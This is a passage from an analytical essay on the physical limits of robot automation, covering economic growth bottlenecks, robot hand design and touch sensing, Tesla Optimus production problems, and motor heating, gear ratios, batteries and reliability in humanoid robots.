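Output could grow many times over without every physical task being automated. If robots could never do more than 95% of today's work, output could still rise 20-fold before the remaining 5% stopped it. At 30% a year, that would take 11 years. If robots could not do a third of the work, output could rise only 3-fold, which would take about four years at the same rate. Growth would probably slow before output reached either limit, as workers became harder to find. With a fixed mix of tasks and 5% of the work left to people, half of all workers would be doing that work by the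 time output had risen tenfold.

Some tasks can also stay human without limiting growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls such work supplementary, as opposed to bottleneck work, which growth depends on. Babysitting and care work, which Binder leaves out of his growing economy, are supplementary, while repairing a power station is a bottleneck. For Binder's purposes, r should therefore count only the labour needed to expand production.

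The more extreme forecasts leave room for far less unautomated work. If the robot stock first doubled in a year, as Forethought estimates, and its growth rate then doubled after every three doublings, the stock would double nine times in just over five years, growing 512-fold. For output to grow as much with a fixed mix of tasks, the unautomated work would have to be less than 0.2% of today's labour. If doubling times fell to days or weeks, it would soon have to be smaller still.

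The residual could start larger than that, however. Once output reached the ceiling, each halving of the residual would allow output to double once more. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and growth still explodes. Hardware research could therefore continue while the economy grew, as long as it removed residual tasks quickly enough. If robots could do 95% of the necessary work at first and output doubled every year, researchers would have a little over four years before the remaining 5% began to limit growth. After that, they would have to halve the residual every year to keep output doubling at that rate.

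## How far are robot hands from human hands?

Much of the physical work that robots might leave to people is handwork, such as pushing a connector fully into place or starting a small screw. Wiseman's case for a hardware leap rests partly on a few figures about hands from the blog Construction Physics. According to his Inference essay, an average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, but NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry only 9 kg and the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a well-known research hand, only 4 kg. Wiseman also compares the human hand's roughly 17,000 touch receptors with the 17 touch sensors on one robot hand and the 94 on another, from the Chinese robot maker Unitree.

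NASA unveiled Robonaut 2 in 2010 and the Shadow hand is a design from the 2000s, and robot hands have changed since then. Brooks traces the receptor count to 1979 work by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, but human hands haven't changed since.

### Strength, joints and speed

Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey that runs to November 2026, mentions a hand with 20 driven joints and a rated payload of 30 kg. On paper that beats the average man. But payload is not grip strength. It is the weight a hand can hold up, which depends on how the hand holds it. A bucket hanging from hooked fingers needs no squeeze at all, whereas an object in a pinch stays up only because of friction:

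greatest weight in a pinch = 2 × friction coefficient × force from each side

If the friction coefficient is 0.5, an object held in a pinch can weigh no more than the force applied from one side. Robonaut 2 could push with about 2.25 kg of force at a fingertip, so it could pinch an object of up to about 2.25 kg, a quarter of its payload. Wiseman's figure of 20 kg for a man is also for lifting, although the passage he quotes calls it grip strength.

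Fingertip force is a better guide to fine work. Men can typically pinch with roughly 70 newtons. Robonaut 2 managed about 22, and DexCo, a research hand with soft hydraulic drive, reaches 34, according to Pei. *RAPID Hand* (2025) describes a low-cost research hand that delivers up to 7 newtons, which its designers consider enough for most dexterous tasks. By the formula above, this hand could pinch an object of about 0.7 kg.

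The table compares some current robot hands with the human hand and the two older robot hands. Most of the figures are claims by the hands' makers or designers. A driven joint is one the robot can move independently. Many hands also have joints that only bend along with others.

| Hand | How it moves | Driven joints | Reported size, strength, touch or working life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Muscles, mostly in the forearm | 27–28, by Elon Musk's count | About 0.4 kg; lifts about 20 kg; 17,000 touch receptors; skin renews itself |
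| Robonaut 2 (2010) | Forearm motors and tendons | 12 | Payload above 9 kg; about 22 newtons at a fingertip |
| Shadow (2000s) | Forearm motors and tendons | 20 | Payload 4 kg; price above $100,000 |
| Wuji | Motors in the hand | 20 | Under 0.6 kg; more than 300,000 grasps |
| Sharpa Wave | Motors in the hand | 22 | Human size; touch array on each finger |
| MIDAS | Motors in the hand | 13 | 283 touch points, each measuring force in three directions; parts under $3,000 |
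| DexLink | Rigid linkages | 16 | 0.32 kg; under $400 |
| DexHand 021 | Tendons | 12 | 1 kg; estimates force to within 0.2 newtons |
| ORCA | Tendons | Up to 16 | 10,000 cycles without failure |
| Tesla Optimus V3 | Forearm motors and tendons | 22 | 25 motors in each forearm |

Robot hands are closest to human hands in how far their joints can move. *DexLink Hand* (2026) gives the joint ranges of its robot hand and of a human hand. The robot's thumb joints have a total range of 365 degrees, compared with about 302 for a human thumb, and the joints in each of its fingers have a total range of 230 to 240 degrees, compared with about 250 for a human finger. Several cheap hands can also form all 33 grips in a standard list of human grasps.

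More driven joints seem to help. *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* (Katzschmann, 2026) tested versions of the ORCA hand with between 2 and 16 driven joints on manipulation and grasping motions, with a person controlling the hand remotely. Versions with more joints scored higher on a combined measure of accuracy and speed. Xiaomi, which makes its own robot hand, studied 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 driven joints had 15–38% higher rates of stable grasping than hands with 6 to 15. The benefit shrank beyond 23. Pei points out that this is a manufacturer's study and not a controlled experiment, but if it is right, the best hands already have about as many driven joints as factory work needs.

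Robot fingers can move fast enough too. The Awiwi hand, from the German aerospace centre DLR, released energy stored in springs to reach about 3,500 degrees a second, more than five times the speed its motors could reach alone. At 600 degrees a second, a finger joint bends through a right angle in 0.15 seconds. People can tap a finger about five times a second, so motors are not obviously too slow. Pulkit Agrawal, a robotics researcher at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that robots move slowly around delicate objects to make up for poor control of force. Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas moves nimbly with empty hands but very slowly when it grasps car parts.

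*Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025), a review of robotic and prosthetic hands, concludes that the best ones can match the number of fingers and joints in a human hand, but that highly dexterous hands often produce less force.

Published experiments may also understate what the newest hands can do. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 studies of robots that learned dexterous tasks and finds that almost all of them used one of four hand models. One of these, the Allegro Hand, appears in 35 of the studies. None of the studies used any of eight other hands that anyone can buy or build from published designs.

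### Motors in the fingers or in the forearm

The conflict between strength and mobility comes largely from where the motors go. If each joint has its own small motor and gearbox in the finger or palm, the robot can control every joint separately, with little slack between motor and joint. A push on the finger can also turn the motor backwards, which lets the finger yield on contact. But a motor small enough to fit in a finger can't push very hard, and it heats up in the tight space. A hand also needs 16 to 20 of these motors, which is expensive.

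Most of the muscles that move human fingers are in the forearm and connect to the fingers by tendons. Robonaut 2 copied this arrangement, with 16 finger motors in the forearm pulling on braided cords. Placing the motors there allows them to be larger and keeps the hand light. However, a cord can only pull, so a finger with three driven joints needs at least four cords, unless springs pull it back. The cords also rub against their guides, stretch under load, and slowly lengthen with use.

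When a cord drives a robot's finger, a small stretch in the cord causes a larger error at the fingertip. If the cord pulls on a joint 10 mm from the joint's axis and stretches by 1 mm, the joint turns about 6 degrees less than the motor's position implies. At the tip of a finger 80 mm long, that is an error of 8 mm, more than the width of most screws. The robot can correct this error if it has a sensor in the joint, but friction still makes the force at the fingertip differ from the force at the motor.

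Bending the wrist also changes the length of the cables' path, which can move the fingers unintentionally. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Optimus V3 hand and arm details revealed in new patents*, Tesla's design runs three cables to each finger and rearranges them from a sideways stack to a vertical one as they cross the wrist, to reduce stretching and friction.

Better software can correct some of these errors. Pei describes a neural network that learned to predict the force in a tendon to within 3% of the motor's maximum, which made the fingertip's movements 50% more accurate. But software can't add strength or stop a cord from fraying.

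Rigid linkages avoid both weak finger motors and stretchy cords. Small motors push rods that bend several joints together, which makes the hand strong, durable and cheap. Pei says that such hands dominate early humanoid robots, and one hand sells for about $930. But most have only six driven joints, so they can hold a tool much better than they can turn it in their fingers. DexLink shows that linkages can drive 16 joints. Several companies moved to mixed designs in 2026, using tendons for a strong grip and motors in the palm to move the fingers sideways. All of these designs rearrange familiar parts, which supports Binder's view that the remaining work is engineering.

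### How long hands last

A hand in constant use wears out quickly. A robot that works 20 hours a day and grasps something every 10 seconds makes 7,200 grasps a day, or 2.6 million a year. The ORCA hand was still working after 10,000 cycles, but that is less than a day and a half of such use. Wuji's maker claims 300,000 grasps for its hand, which is about six weeks.

That would be expensive, but the robot might still be worth using. Pei reports that a hand with 22 driven joints now costs about $6,500. If such a hand lasted six weeks at this pace, it would cost about $8 per working hour, or $15 for a pair. This is half the $30 hourly wage in Binder's calculation, so robots working at human speed could still save money. At a third of human speed, a pair that lasted the same number of hours would cost about $46 for each hour's worth of human work, which is more than hiring a person. But slower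 robots grasp less often, so their hands should last more hours.

Some designers build hands to survive rough use. The Awiwi hand withstood a blow from a 500-gram hammer, and ORCA's joints pop out of place before they break. Such hands make it practical for robots to learn by trial and error, as shock-absorbing motors did for walking.

### Tesla's trouble with hands

Tesla's work on its humanoid robot, Optimus, is the best-documented case of a manufacturer struggling to mass-produce robot hands. TechSpot's *Tesla temporarily halts mass production of Optimus robots citing design challenges*, relaying a 2025 report by the technology publication The Information, says that Tesla had stockpiled robot bodies without hands or forearms. Electrek passed on second-hand reports from suppliers in China that the hands could carry too little and that transmission parts wore out early. Teslarati's *Tesla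 is stumped on how to engineer this Optimus part* recounts that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors on a call in late 2025 that the hand and forearm were harder to engineer than the rest of the robot combined.

By early 2026 he was saying that Tesla had solved the hardest problems, including human-level dexterity. Production rose to several hundred robots a week in August, but the hands were still causing trouble, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată*, a Romanian summary of that report, says that the hand and forearm contain more than 100 screws and other small parts. Workers still fit many of these manually because the automatic equipment can't always line them up. Some touch sensors have also malfunctioned. Tangermann (2026), in *Tesla Reportedly Can't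 Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*, says that Tesla is developing a "sensing glove", which would let it replace the touch sensors without replacing the hand. Both articles rely on The Information's reporting, so neither confirms it independently.

Musk's own remarks confirm much of it. In October 2026, Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder than it sounds* quoted him calling fine motor skills "shockingly difficult". He said it was hard to find touch sensors that flex and don't break after a few thousand cycles. At 7,200 grasps a day, sensors that did would break within a day. He also said nobody had yet shown a robot combining precision with force, for example by driving a small self-tapping screw into wood.

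Tesla patented and then abandoned a finger joint whose surfaces were meant to roll smoothly against each other. "This one didn't actually work," Musk wrote after the patent appeared. Teslarati's *Elon Musk reveals shocking Tesla Optimus patent detail* says that the joint had looked promising in simulations but failed in physical tests. That would support Wiseman's claim that nobody can design hardware by simulation alone, but Musk doesn't mention simulations in his quoted comments.

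Later that October, Tesla told shareholders that it was building its first "production-quality" robots, as Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports. Musk expects work on reliability and service life to last until the end of 2027. According to Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase*, he said it would make no sense to sell a robot that broke down after a few weeks.

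Most of these complaints concern durability and assembly, so they don't show that the hands need a new kind of component. Touch sensors may be an exception, if no known material is both soft enough to feel with and tough enough to last. A replaceable glove works around that problem. Tesla is also only one company, and its hand is unusually ambitious. In China, market trackers expect shipments of dexterous hands to rise from about 19,000 in 2025 to 70,000 in 2026, which suggests that at least some of them work.

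### What human skin measures

The 17,000 receptors Johansson describes lie in the hairless skin of the palm and fingers, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. They come in four kinds. Two respond mainly to changes and stop signalling under steady pressure, while the other two signal throughout. In each pair, receptors of one kind each sense a small patch of skin, and those of the other kind each sense a large one.

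Consider a mechanic who reaches behind a panel to drive a screw that she cannot see:

- **Merkel cells** respond to gentle, lasting pressure on a small patch. They let her feel the shape of the screw's head and tell which way round it is.
- **Meissner corpuscles** pick up faint vibrations as the screw begins to slip, so that she tightens her grip before dropping it.
- **Pacinian corpuscles** lie deeper and detect faster vibrations over a wide area. Through the handle of the screwdriver, she feels its tip click into the slot.
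- **Ruffini endings** sense stretching of the skin. As the screw tightens, the handle drags on her fingers, and she can feel how hard it is resisting.

Sensors in her muscles and tendons also measure how far each muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling, so she would have some sense of force even if her skin felt nothing.

### How robots measure touch

Robots have four main ways to measure contact at their surface. The simplest is a resistive sensor, which contains a material that conducts electricity better when squeezed. These sensors are cheap and thin. Engineers can arrange them in a grid and read them by row and column, so about 1,000 points need only 64 wires. However, one broken wire then disables a whole row. The readings also drift over time, and the same force can give a different reading depending on whether the pressure is rising or falling. Basic versions measure how hard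 something presses but not whether it is dragging sideways.

A capacitive sensor has two conducting layers with soft insulation between them. The amount of charge the layers hold at a given voltage, called the capacitance, depends on the gap:

capacitance = constant × area ÷ gap

If a touch narrows the gap by 10%, the capacitance rises by about 11%, which makes the sensor good at detecting light contact. But moisture, nearby metal and electrical noise from the motors can also change the reading, so the sensor needs shielding, which adds bulk.

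A magnetic sensor has a soft skin containing small magnets or magnetic particles, and a chip underneath that measures their field. Pressing the skin moves the magnets, and the chip can measure the movement in three directions, including sideways. The skin needs no wires, so a worn one is easy to replace. But the hand's own motors can disturb the field, and so can steel tools the robot needs to use, such as screwdrivers.

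The most detailed touch sensors put a camera behind soft gel. Coloured lights shine on the inside of the gel from different angles, and when an object presses into it, the shading shows the object's shape. The movement of dots printed on the gel shows sideways forces. These sensors can capture very fine texture, but they are bulky and hard to wrap around a palm, and the gel scratches and tears.

Counting sensors works badly for this last type. A fingertip with one camera behind gel has a single sensor, but a modest camera has 640 × 480, or about 307,000, pixels. That is 18 times the number of touch receptors in a whole human hand, but the comparison overstates the robot's sense of touch, because neighbouring pixels record almost the same patch of gel and the rest of the hand may have no touch sensors. At 60 pictures a second, the camera can also follow vibrations of only up to 30 a second,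 while Pacinian corpuscles respond to hundreds.

The number of sensors can mislead for ordinary sensors as well, because it doesn't show whether a hand can detect the events that its task depends on, such as the start of a slip. MIDAS has 283 touch points, three times as many as the Unitree hand that Wiseman mentions, and each point measures force in three directions, but the important test is still whether it can detect those events.

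Some robot hands can also sense contact from the load on their motors or tendons, without a sensitive skin. DexHand 021 estimates forces to within 0.2 newtons this way, about the weight of a 20-gram letter. That is accurate enough to handle a paper cup but probably not a match.

### Does dexterity depend on touch?

Brooks thinks companies are trying to teach robots dexterity from the wrong data. Neural networks work well on speech, images and text, he argues, only because engineers first converted the raw signals into a form that kept what people need to understand them. Speech software, for example, splits sound into frequency bands, using methods developed for the telephone network. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and play back touch. Figure and Tesla are training their humanoids largely on video of people at work. Video shows where the fingers go but not what they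 feel, and the hand often blocks the view of where it touches an object.

His best-known evidence is a pair of videos from Johansson's laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to take a match from the box and fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. She eventually fumbles a match into position and lights it, but the whole task takes her about four times as long.

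Binder points out that she still lights the match in the end. He thinks touch makes the task quicker and more reliable but isn't essential. A robot that slow could still do five-eighths of a person's daily work by running for 20 hours a day. So even a poor sense of touch might be good enough for many jobs, especially if the robot were cheap.

But the anaesthetic numbed only her fingertips. She could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, so she had much more sensory information than a robot without touch sensors. She also fumbled several times, which does little harm with matches but could do a lot with a live wire or a glass vial. On the other hand, she had no time to get used to the numbness, and with weeks of practice she might have become much faster. One person doing one task can't establish how much touch a robot needs, but the videos do show that fine work is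 possible without feeling in the fingertips, though much harder.

Brooks's argument about data is stronger than his argument about matches, but neither is conclusive. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that her team had been surprised by how far robots could get by learning positions, without any other sensing. She still thinks a robot trained on an internet's worth of such data would very likely need something more. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, said force control is not required for every useful task, but he could not imagine useful autonomous humanoids without it.

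Researchers have begun to collect better data. Agrawal's group at MIT built a device that fixes a robot hand about 10 cm from the operator's own hand. The robot's fingers copy the operator's and record what they touch, and the operator can feel the forces on the robot's joints. Liber-0, a robot-learning project, found that 10,000 hours of glove recordings trained robots better than two million hours of web video when the later training was the same. This supports Brooks's point that the kind of data matters, but it doesn't show how much touch contributed, because a glove also tracks the fingers more accurately than a camera does.

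### Testing robots with and without touch

The cleanest way to measure how much touch helps a robot is to train the same robot twice by the same method, once with its touch signals on and once with them off. The hand's soft skin should stay on both times, because it improves grip even without the signals. The people providing the demonstrations should also work under the same conditions as the robot, because if they can feel the object and the robot can't, it may copy decisions that depended on information it doesn't have.

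Such a test needs many attempts. Suppose a robot succeeds 17 times out of 20 with touch and 14 times out of 20 without it. The success rates are 85% and 70%, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be luck. Abuelsamen found that only 70 of the 113 studies reported how many attempts a success rate was based on, and that the studies defined success differently. Even for picking up an object, one study required the robot to hold it for 20 seconds and another for half a second.

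Other experiments show that a robot hand can do some tasks with very little touch sensing. In one that Abuelsamen describes, a hand rotated objects without cameras, using only 16 touch sensors across its fingers and palm. Each sensor could detect only whether it was in contact. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors, roughly a thousand times as many, so the result counts against treating that number as a target. But lighting a match is much harder than rotating an object, because the robot would have to feel which end it was holding and how hard it could press before the stick broke.

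Improving the touch sensors could also make old training data less useful. Different cameras produce similar pictures, but a magnetic skin and a camera behind gel produce completely different readings from the same contact. Pei finds little evidence so far that skills learned with one touch sensor carry over to another. A company that fits its robots with a better skin may therefore have to collect much of its touch data again, so the new hardware might take time to improve what the robots can do.

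## Why do motors, gears and batteries limit robots?

A strong motor is hard to fit into a finger because motors get hot when they push hard. Inside a motor, electric current flows through copper wire and pushes against magnets. The push grows in step with the current, but the heat grows with the current squared:

torque = torque constant × current

heat = electrical resistance × current²

Doubling the torque therefore takes twice the current and produces four times the heat. Overheating damages the motor, so a robot has to pause or shut down before the motor gets too hot.

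### How long a joint can hold a load

The arm that held out a cup of coffee needed 11.2 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder. *Design and Characterization of 3D Printed, Open-Source Actuators for Legged Locomotion* (2022) gives the properties of a $62 motor that could supply this torque. Without a reducer, the motor would need 107 amperes and would give off about 8,700 watts of heat, several times as much as an electric kettle. With a 100:1 reducer that is 80% efficient, it would need only 1.3 amperes and would give off 1.4 watts.

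Heavier loads are harder to sustain because they make a robot's motors heat up faster. *RAIPAL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid arm built at KAIST, a South Korean university. Each of its shoulder and elbow joints has a 1.5 kg actuator with a gear ratio of 22, which can supply 56 newton-metres for 30 minutes or 180 for 26 seconds. The higher torque produces about ten times the heat, which builds up in the wire faster than it can spread into the metal around it. If only the total heat mattered, the actuator could sustain that torque for almost three minutes. For such short efforts, torque² × time stays roughly constant, so at 90 newton-metres, half its peak torque, the actuator should last four times as long, or about 104 seconds.

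Over longer periods, the torque the arm can hold depends on how fast it gets rid of heat. The actuator that swings the arm forward can shed 43 watts without exceeding 80°C, so it can hold 64 newton-metres indefinitely. An identical actuator that rotates the upper arm can shed only 28 watts and hold 47 newton-metres, because the parts around it carry less heat away. Good software could reduce the torque needed by keeping the arm close to the body or resting a heavy object on a table, but it can't change how much heat a motor produces at a given torque.

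### What a high gear ratio costs

Since a reducer saves so much heat, it might seem best to use the highest ratio available. But a reducer also magnifies the motor's inertia, which is its resistance to changes in speed. With a ratio of 100, the motor turns 100 times as fast as the joint, so anyone who pushes the arm has to speed up the motor 100 times as much. They are also pushing through the gears in the wrong direction, which makes the motor another 100 times harder to move:

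inertia felt at the joint = gear ratio² × motor inertia

The table shows roughly what would happen if Kim and colleagues kept their motor but changed its reducer, assuming that friction and weight stayed the same. The last column gives the extra mass that someone would feel when pushing a robot's hand 0.6 m from the joint.

| Gear ratio | Torque for 30 minutes | Top speed | Heat when holding the same load | Extra mass felt at the hand |
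|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 newton-metres | 3,200 degrees a second | 19 times as much | 0.01 kg |
| 22 (actual) | 56 newton-metres | 730 degrees a second | – | 0.16 kg |
| 100 | 255 newton-metres | 160 degrees a second | One twentieth as much | 3.3 kg |

With a gear ratio of 100, the arm would be very strong, but its shoulder would turn at less than a third of the speed people reach in sports. In a collision, the hand would hit as if it were 3.3 kg heavier. A spring between the reducer and the arm can soften the blow, but it doesn't reduce the motor's high inertia. *Reacting to Contact* (2022) therefore treats a joint's stiffness and inertia as separate properties.

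High gear ratios usually add friction as well. Sunbeam (2025) explains in *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* that the added friction and inertia make a joint slower to adjust its force, which matters when a robot touches something. According to *Tello Leg* (2022), as the ratio rises, a joint's resistance to being pushed backwards grows faster than its torque density.

This trade-off follows from physics, but designers can choose a gear ratio to suit the task. A factory arm that repeats an exact path can use a high ratio because it rarely needs to yield. A robot needs to yield when it helps someone out of a chair or fits a part into a socket by feel.

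### Why fingers are harder than arms

Small motors are also weaker for their weight. Shrinking a motor to a quarter of its size in every dimension cuts its weight to 1/64. If each square millimetre of wire still carries the same current, the torque falls to 1/256, because the wires carry 1/16 of the current, are a quarter as long, and push a quarter as far from the axis.

The small motor does have one advantage, which is that it has four times as much surface for its volume and so cools better. It can give off four times as much heat per kilogram, which allows twice the current in each square millimetre of wire. That raises the torque to 1/128 of the original. The motor is 1/64 of the weight but has 1/128 of the torque, so its torque per kilogram has halved. In general, if the magnetic field stays the same and motors cool through their surface:

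torque per kilogram ∝ √(motor length)

Torque density falls even more steeply with size among actuators on the market. *Draft* (2026), which presents a tool for designing robots, finds that an actuator's mass rises with its peak torque to the power of 0.666. An actuator with an eighth of the torque therefore weighs a quarter as much and has half the torque density. For the same change in weight, the square-root rule predicts a loss of only about a fifth, but it applies to sustained torque, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

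Small size would matter less if a finger only had to move itself, since a smaller limb needs much less torque. *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware*, by Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, points out that small machines are stronger for their size than large ones, just as ants can lift many times their weight and elephants can't jump. *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots* (2026) supports this with simulations of walking robots. If a robot's weight grows with the cube of its leg length, the torque it needs grows roughly with the fourth power.

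Smaller fingers still have to hold the same objects. Matching a typical man's pinch of 70 newtons at the tip of an 80 mm finger takes 5.6 newton-metres of torque at the finger's base joint. The small actuators in the KAIST arm's forearm can't sustain that, although each weighs 0.36 kg, almost as much as a whole human hand. Designers have to fit 16 to 20 motors into a hand, so they use much smaller ones with much higher gear ratios, which makes the fingers stiff and slow to yield.

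Moving the motors to the forearm gives them more room, but Hurst thinks even motors there will need such high gear ratios that a push on the finger won't turn them. He expects robot fingers to have springs in their drives so that they can yield and survive knocks. But springs slow the control of force, as Sunbeam notes. *Multilayer microhydraulic actuators with speed and force configurations* proposes replacing the motors with tiny fluid-driven actuators that need no gears.

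### Motors and muscles

For larger joints, motors compare well with muscle. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) compares the parts that animals and robots use to run. *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* (Riener, Rabezzana and Zimmermann, 2023) does the same for humans and 27 robots with legs. The table gives some of their findings.

| Property | Muscle | Electric motor | Source |
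|---|---|---|---|
| Peak torque per kilogram | 6–133 newton-metres | 14–164 newton-metres | Burden and colleagues |
| Power per kilogram | 50–350 watts | 1,000–10,000 watts | Burden and colleagues |
| Efficiency when moving | About 30% in most animals | Can exceed 90% | Burden and colleagues |
| Response | Slower, because force depends on chemical processes | Faster | Riener and colleagues |
| Compliance | Tendons stretch; opposing muscles can stiffen a joint | Needs springs or careful force control | Riener and colleagues |

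Power-to-weight figures for motors and muscle are uncertain. Riener and colleagues give 312 watts per kilogram for motors, or about double with active cooling. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* gives 100 for motors and 500 for muscle, which reverses the ranking. The figure for motors depends on the kind of motor, how long it has to run and which parts the researchers weighed. Riener and colleagues warn that published figures often leave out gearboxes, cooling and batteries. The lower figures may be more accurate for a robot hand full of small motors.

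The efficiency figures apply only to movement. A motor holding a weight in place does no mechanical work, so all its electricity turns into heat unless a brake or a stiff gearbox takes the load. Muscles also use energy to hold things, and they tire. Kim and colleagues use a standard result that people can hold only about 15% of their maximum load indefinitely. For a fairly strong man's shoulder, that is 17 newton-metres, while their robot's shoulder can sustain 64. The robot's arm is heavier than a man's and needs some of this torque to hold itself up, but it still outlasts people at nearly every load.

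Motors outperform muscle most clearly where weight hardly matters. Industrial arms can carry up to 2,300 kg, as Binder points out, because they stand on a factory floor and draw power from the mains. Muscle's advantages are that it fits around bones and across several joints, and that it heals.

Burden and colleagues conclude that animals outrun robots because their parts work better together, not because the parts are better. This weakens Wiseman's argument that robots need artificial muscle, at least for legs. But combining motors, springs and frames well is also a hardware problem, so the finding doesn't show that better software is enough. The review also doesn't settle the matter for hands, where space is much tighter.

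### Robots that overheat

Many humanoids overheat, even though motors can outlast muscle. *TWIST* (2025) describes a system that lets an operator control a humanoid's whole body. The robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially in tasks that required crouching. A robot's frame carries most of its weight when its legs are straight, but the motors have to hold it up in a crouch. If 20 kg rests on one leg and its weight acts 20 cm from the knee joint, the knee motor must supply 39 newton-metres of torque just to keep the knee still.

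The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports similar problems with the G1, a popular humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. Reyk Knuhtsen, who covers robotics at the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on a podcast in July 2026 that a year or two earlier the G1 could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before it had to cool for 30 minutes to an hour. Since Unitree improved the design, operators have been getting 5 to 15 minutes of work with 10 minutes of rest.

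Robots could take turns to cover these breaks. To keep one G1 working at all times, an owner would need three robots if each worked for five minutes at a stretch, or fewer than two on average if each managed 15. Binder gives the G1's list price as $13,500, so the robots would cost between $22,500 and $40,500, compared with the $30,000 he assumes for a robot in his payback calculation. Overheating at this level wouldn't invalidate that calculation, though a G1 with a light box does much less than the worker he has in mind.

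*Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026) describes how Inami, Sato and their colleagues kept a G1 from overheating in races in Beijing in August 2026. At first, the robot shut down and fell after running about 50 m. The team attached metal plates to carry heat away from the leg motors, trained the control policy to use less torque at the hips, and programmed the robot to slow down as it neared its temperature limit. It then finished the 1,500 m in 7 minutes 44 seconds, with its hottest motor electronics 11°C below the cutoff. All the team's additions, including a camera and a computer, weighed only 1.5 kg.

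Design and software therefore caused part of the G1's problem, but heat still determined its pace in every race. The team mentions another humanoid, which won a half-marathon, that used liquid cooling and gears designed for running.

Price can also affect how soon a robot overheats. *The Open Ant* (2026) tested a small research robot for an hour, loading it until its joints couldn't move. A motor in the cheaper version shut down after about 30 minutes, while a version with stronger motors and a heat sink stayed within its temperature limit throughout. Understanding AI isn't sure how common overheating is among other humanoids, because researchers mostly buy robots from Unitree, which keeps its prices low.

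Earlier robots from other makers had the same problem. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes a robot built for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest in simulated disaster zones. The robot's legs could overheat if it stood on stairs with one leg raised, so the team skipped the stairs on its first run, even though it had 26 minutes left. Many other teams used cooling for their motors.

*Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning* (2024) notes that cooling and bigger motors are hard to fit into a robot with human proportions and weight. This is a constraint only if the robot has to be shaped like a person. The paper also uses software to estimate the temperature inside each motor, which lets a robot work closer to its limit without damage.

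### Batteries

A kilogram of body fat supplies about 6.7 kilowatt-hours of usable energy, more than 30 times the roughly 0.2 that a kilogram of robot battery supplies (Burden, 2024, *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots*). Motors waste less energy than muscles do, which narrows the gap. If motors are 90% efficient and muscles 30%, a kilogram of fat yields about 11 times as much useful work as a kilogram of battery.

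In the four-legged robots that Burden lists, batteries make up about 9% of the weight. A 70 kg humanoid with the same share would carry 6.3 kg of batteries, holding about 1.3 kilowatt-hours. If the robot used 500 watts, it could work for two and a half hours. Twice as many batteries would give it a little over four and a half hours instead of five, because it would use more power to carry the extra weight.

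Some robots last much longer by walking efficiently. Riener and colleagues list Durus, a two-legged robot from 2013 that could walk for five hours. Another, Ranger, walked 65 km in about 31 hours on one charge. But Ranger was built to set distance records on smooth ground, and Burden and colleagues point out that a small rock could trip it.

In a factory, short battery life is mainly a matter of cost and planning. A robot that worked for two and a half hours and charged for one could work 17 hours a day, or longer with battery swaps. It could also charge while its motors cooled. Short battery life is a more serious problem for a robot repairing a power line far from any socket, and better AI could help only by saving energy. Petrol is one alternative outdoors. BigDog, a four-legged robot with a petrol engine, got about 2.7 kilowatt-hours of useful energy from each kilogram of fuel and tank,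 according to Burden and colleagues, more than ten times what a battery supplies. But the engine delivered far less power for its weight than a battery does, and Riener and colleagues left BigDog out of their comparison partly because its noise and exhaust make it unsuitable indoors. Burden and colleagues know of no fundamental barrier to a power source that both stores plenty of energy and delivers high power.

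### Breakdowns

The more joints a robot has, the more often one will fail. The G1 has 29 driven joints. If each lasted 10,000 hours on average, one would fail about every 345 hours, or every 17 days at 20 hours of work a day. For the robot to average a year between joint failures, each joint would have to last more than 200,000 hours on average. Each joint in a six-joint arm would need to last only about a fifth as long.

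Parts that seem unimportant can also cause failures. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told Understanding AI that a few of the company's robots developed a fault after some time in use. When one of them crouched, a leg failed and the robot fell over, but the leg worked again once the robot stood up. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps, until crouching pulled a cable loose and straightening the leg pushed it back in.

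Ordinary engineering can fix a fault like this, for example with a stiffer board or a better connector. Finding the fault is harder, because it appeared only after thousands of steps. A very capable AI might trace it sooner from the robots' records or check every cable in the design for similar weaknesses. But it would still have to predict how the board would age, or wait for robots to wear out.

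### Falls and wheels

Most humanoids have to keep adjusting their balance, so they fall if their motors stop. A G1 weighs 35 kg. If its centre of gravity dropped 60 cm, the fall would release about 200 joules, roughly six times the energy the KAIST arm lost in each blow when it hammered nails. A heavier, taller robot would do more harm. Cutting the power, the usual way to make a dangerous machine safe, could therefore injure someone standing beside a humanoid.

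Makers deal with this in different ways. Agility keeps its robots in enclosures away from workers, but plans to let them work near people by making them slow down or stop when someone approaches. The robot company 1X makes its humanoid light and soft, but still won't let families with young children join its home trials.

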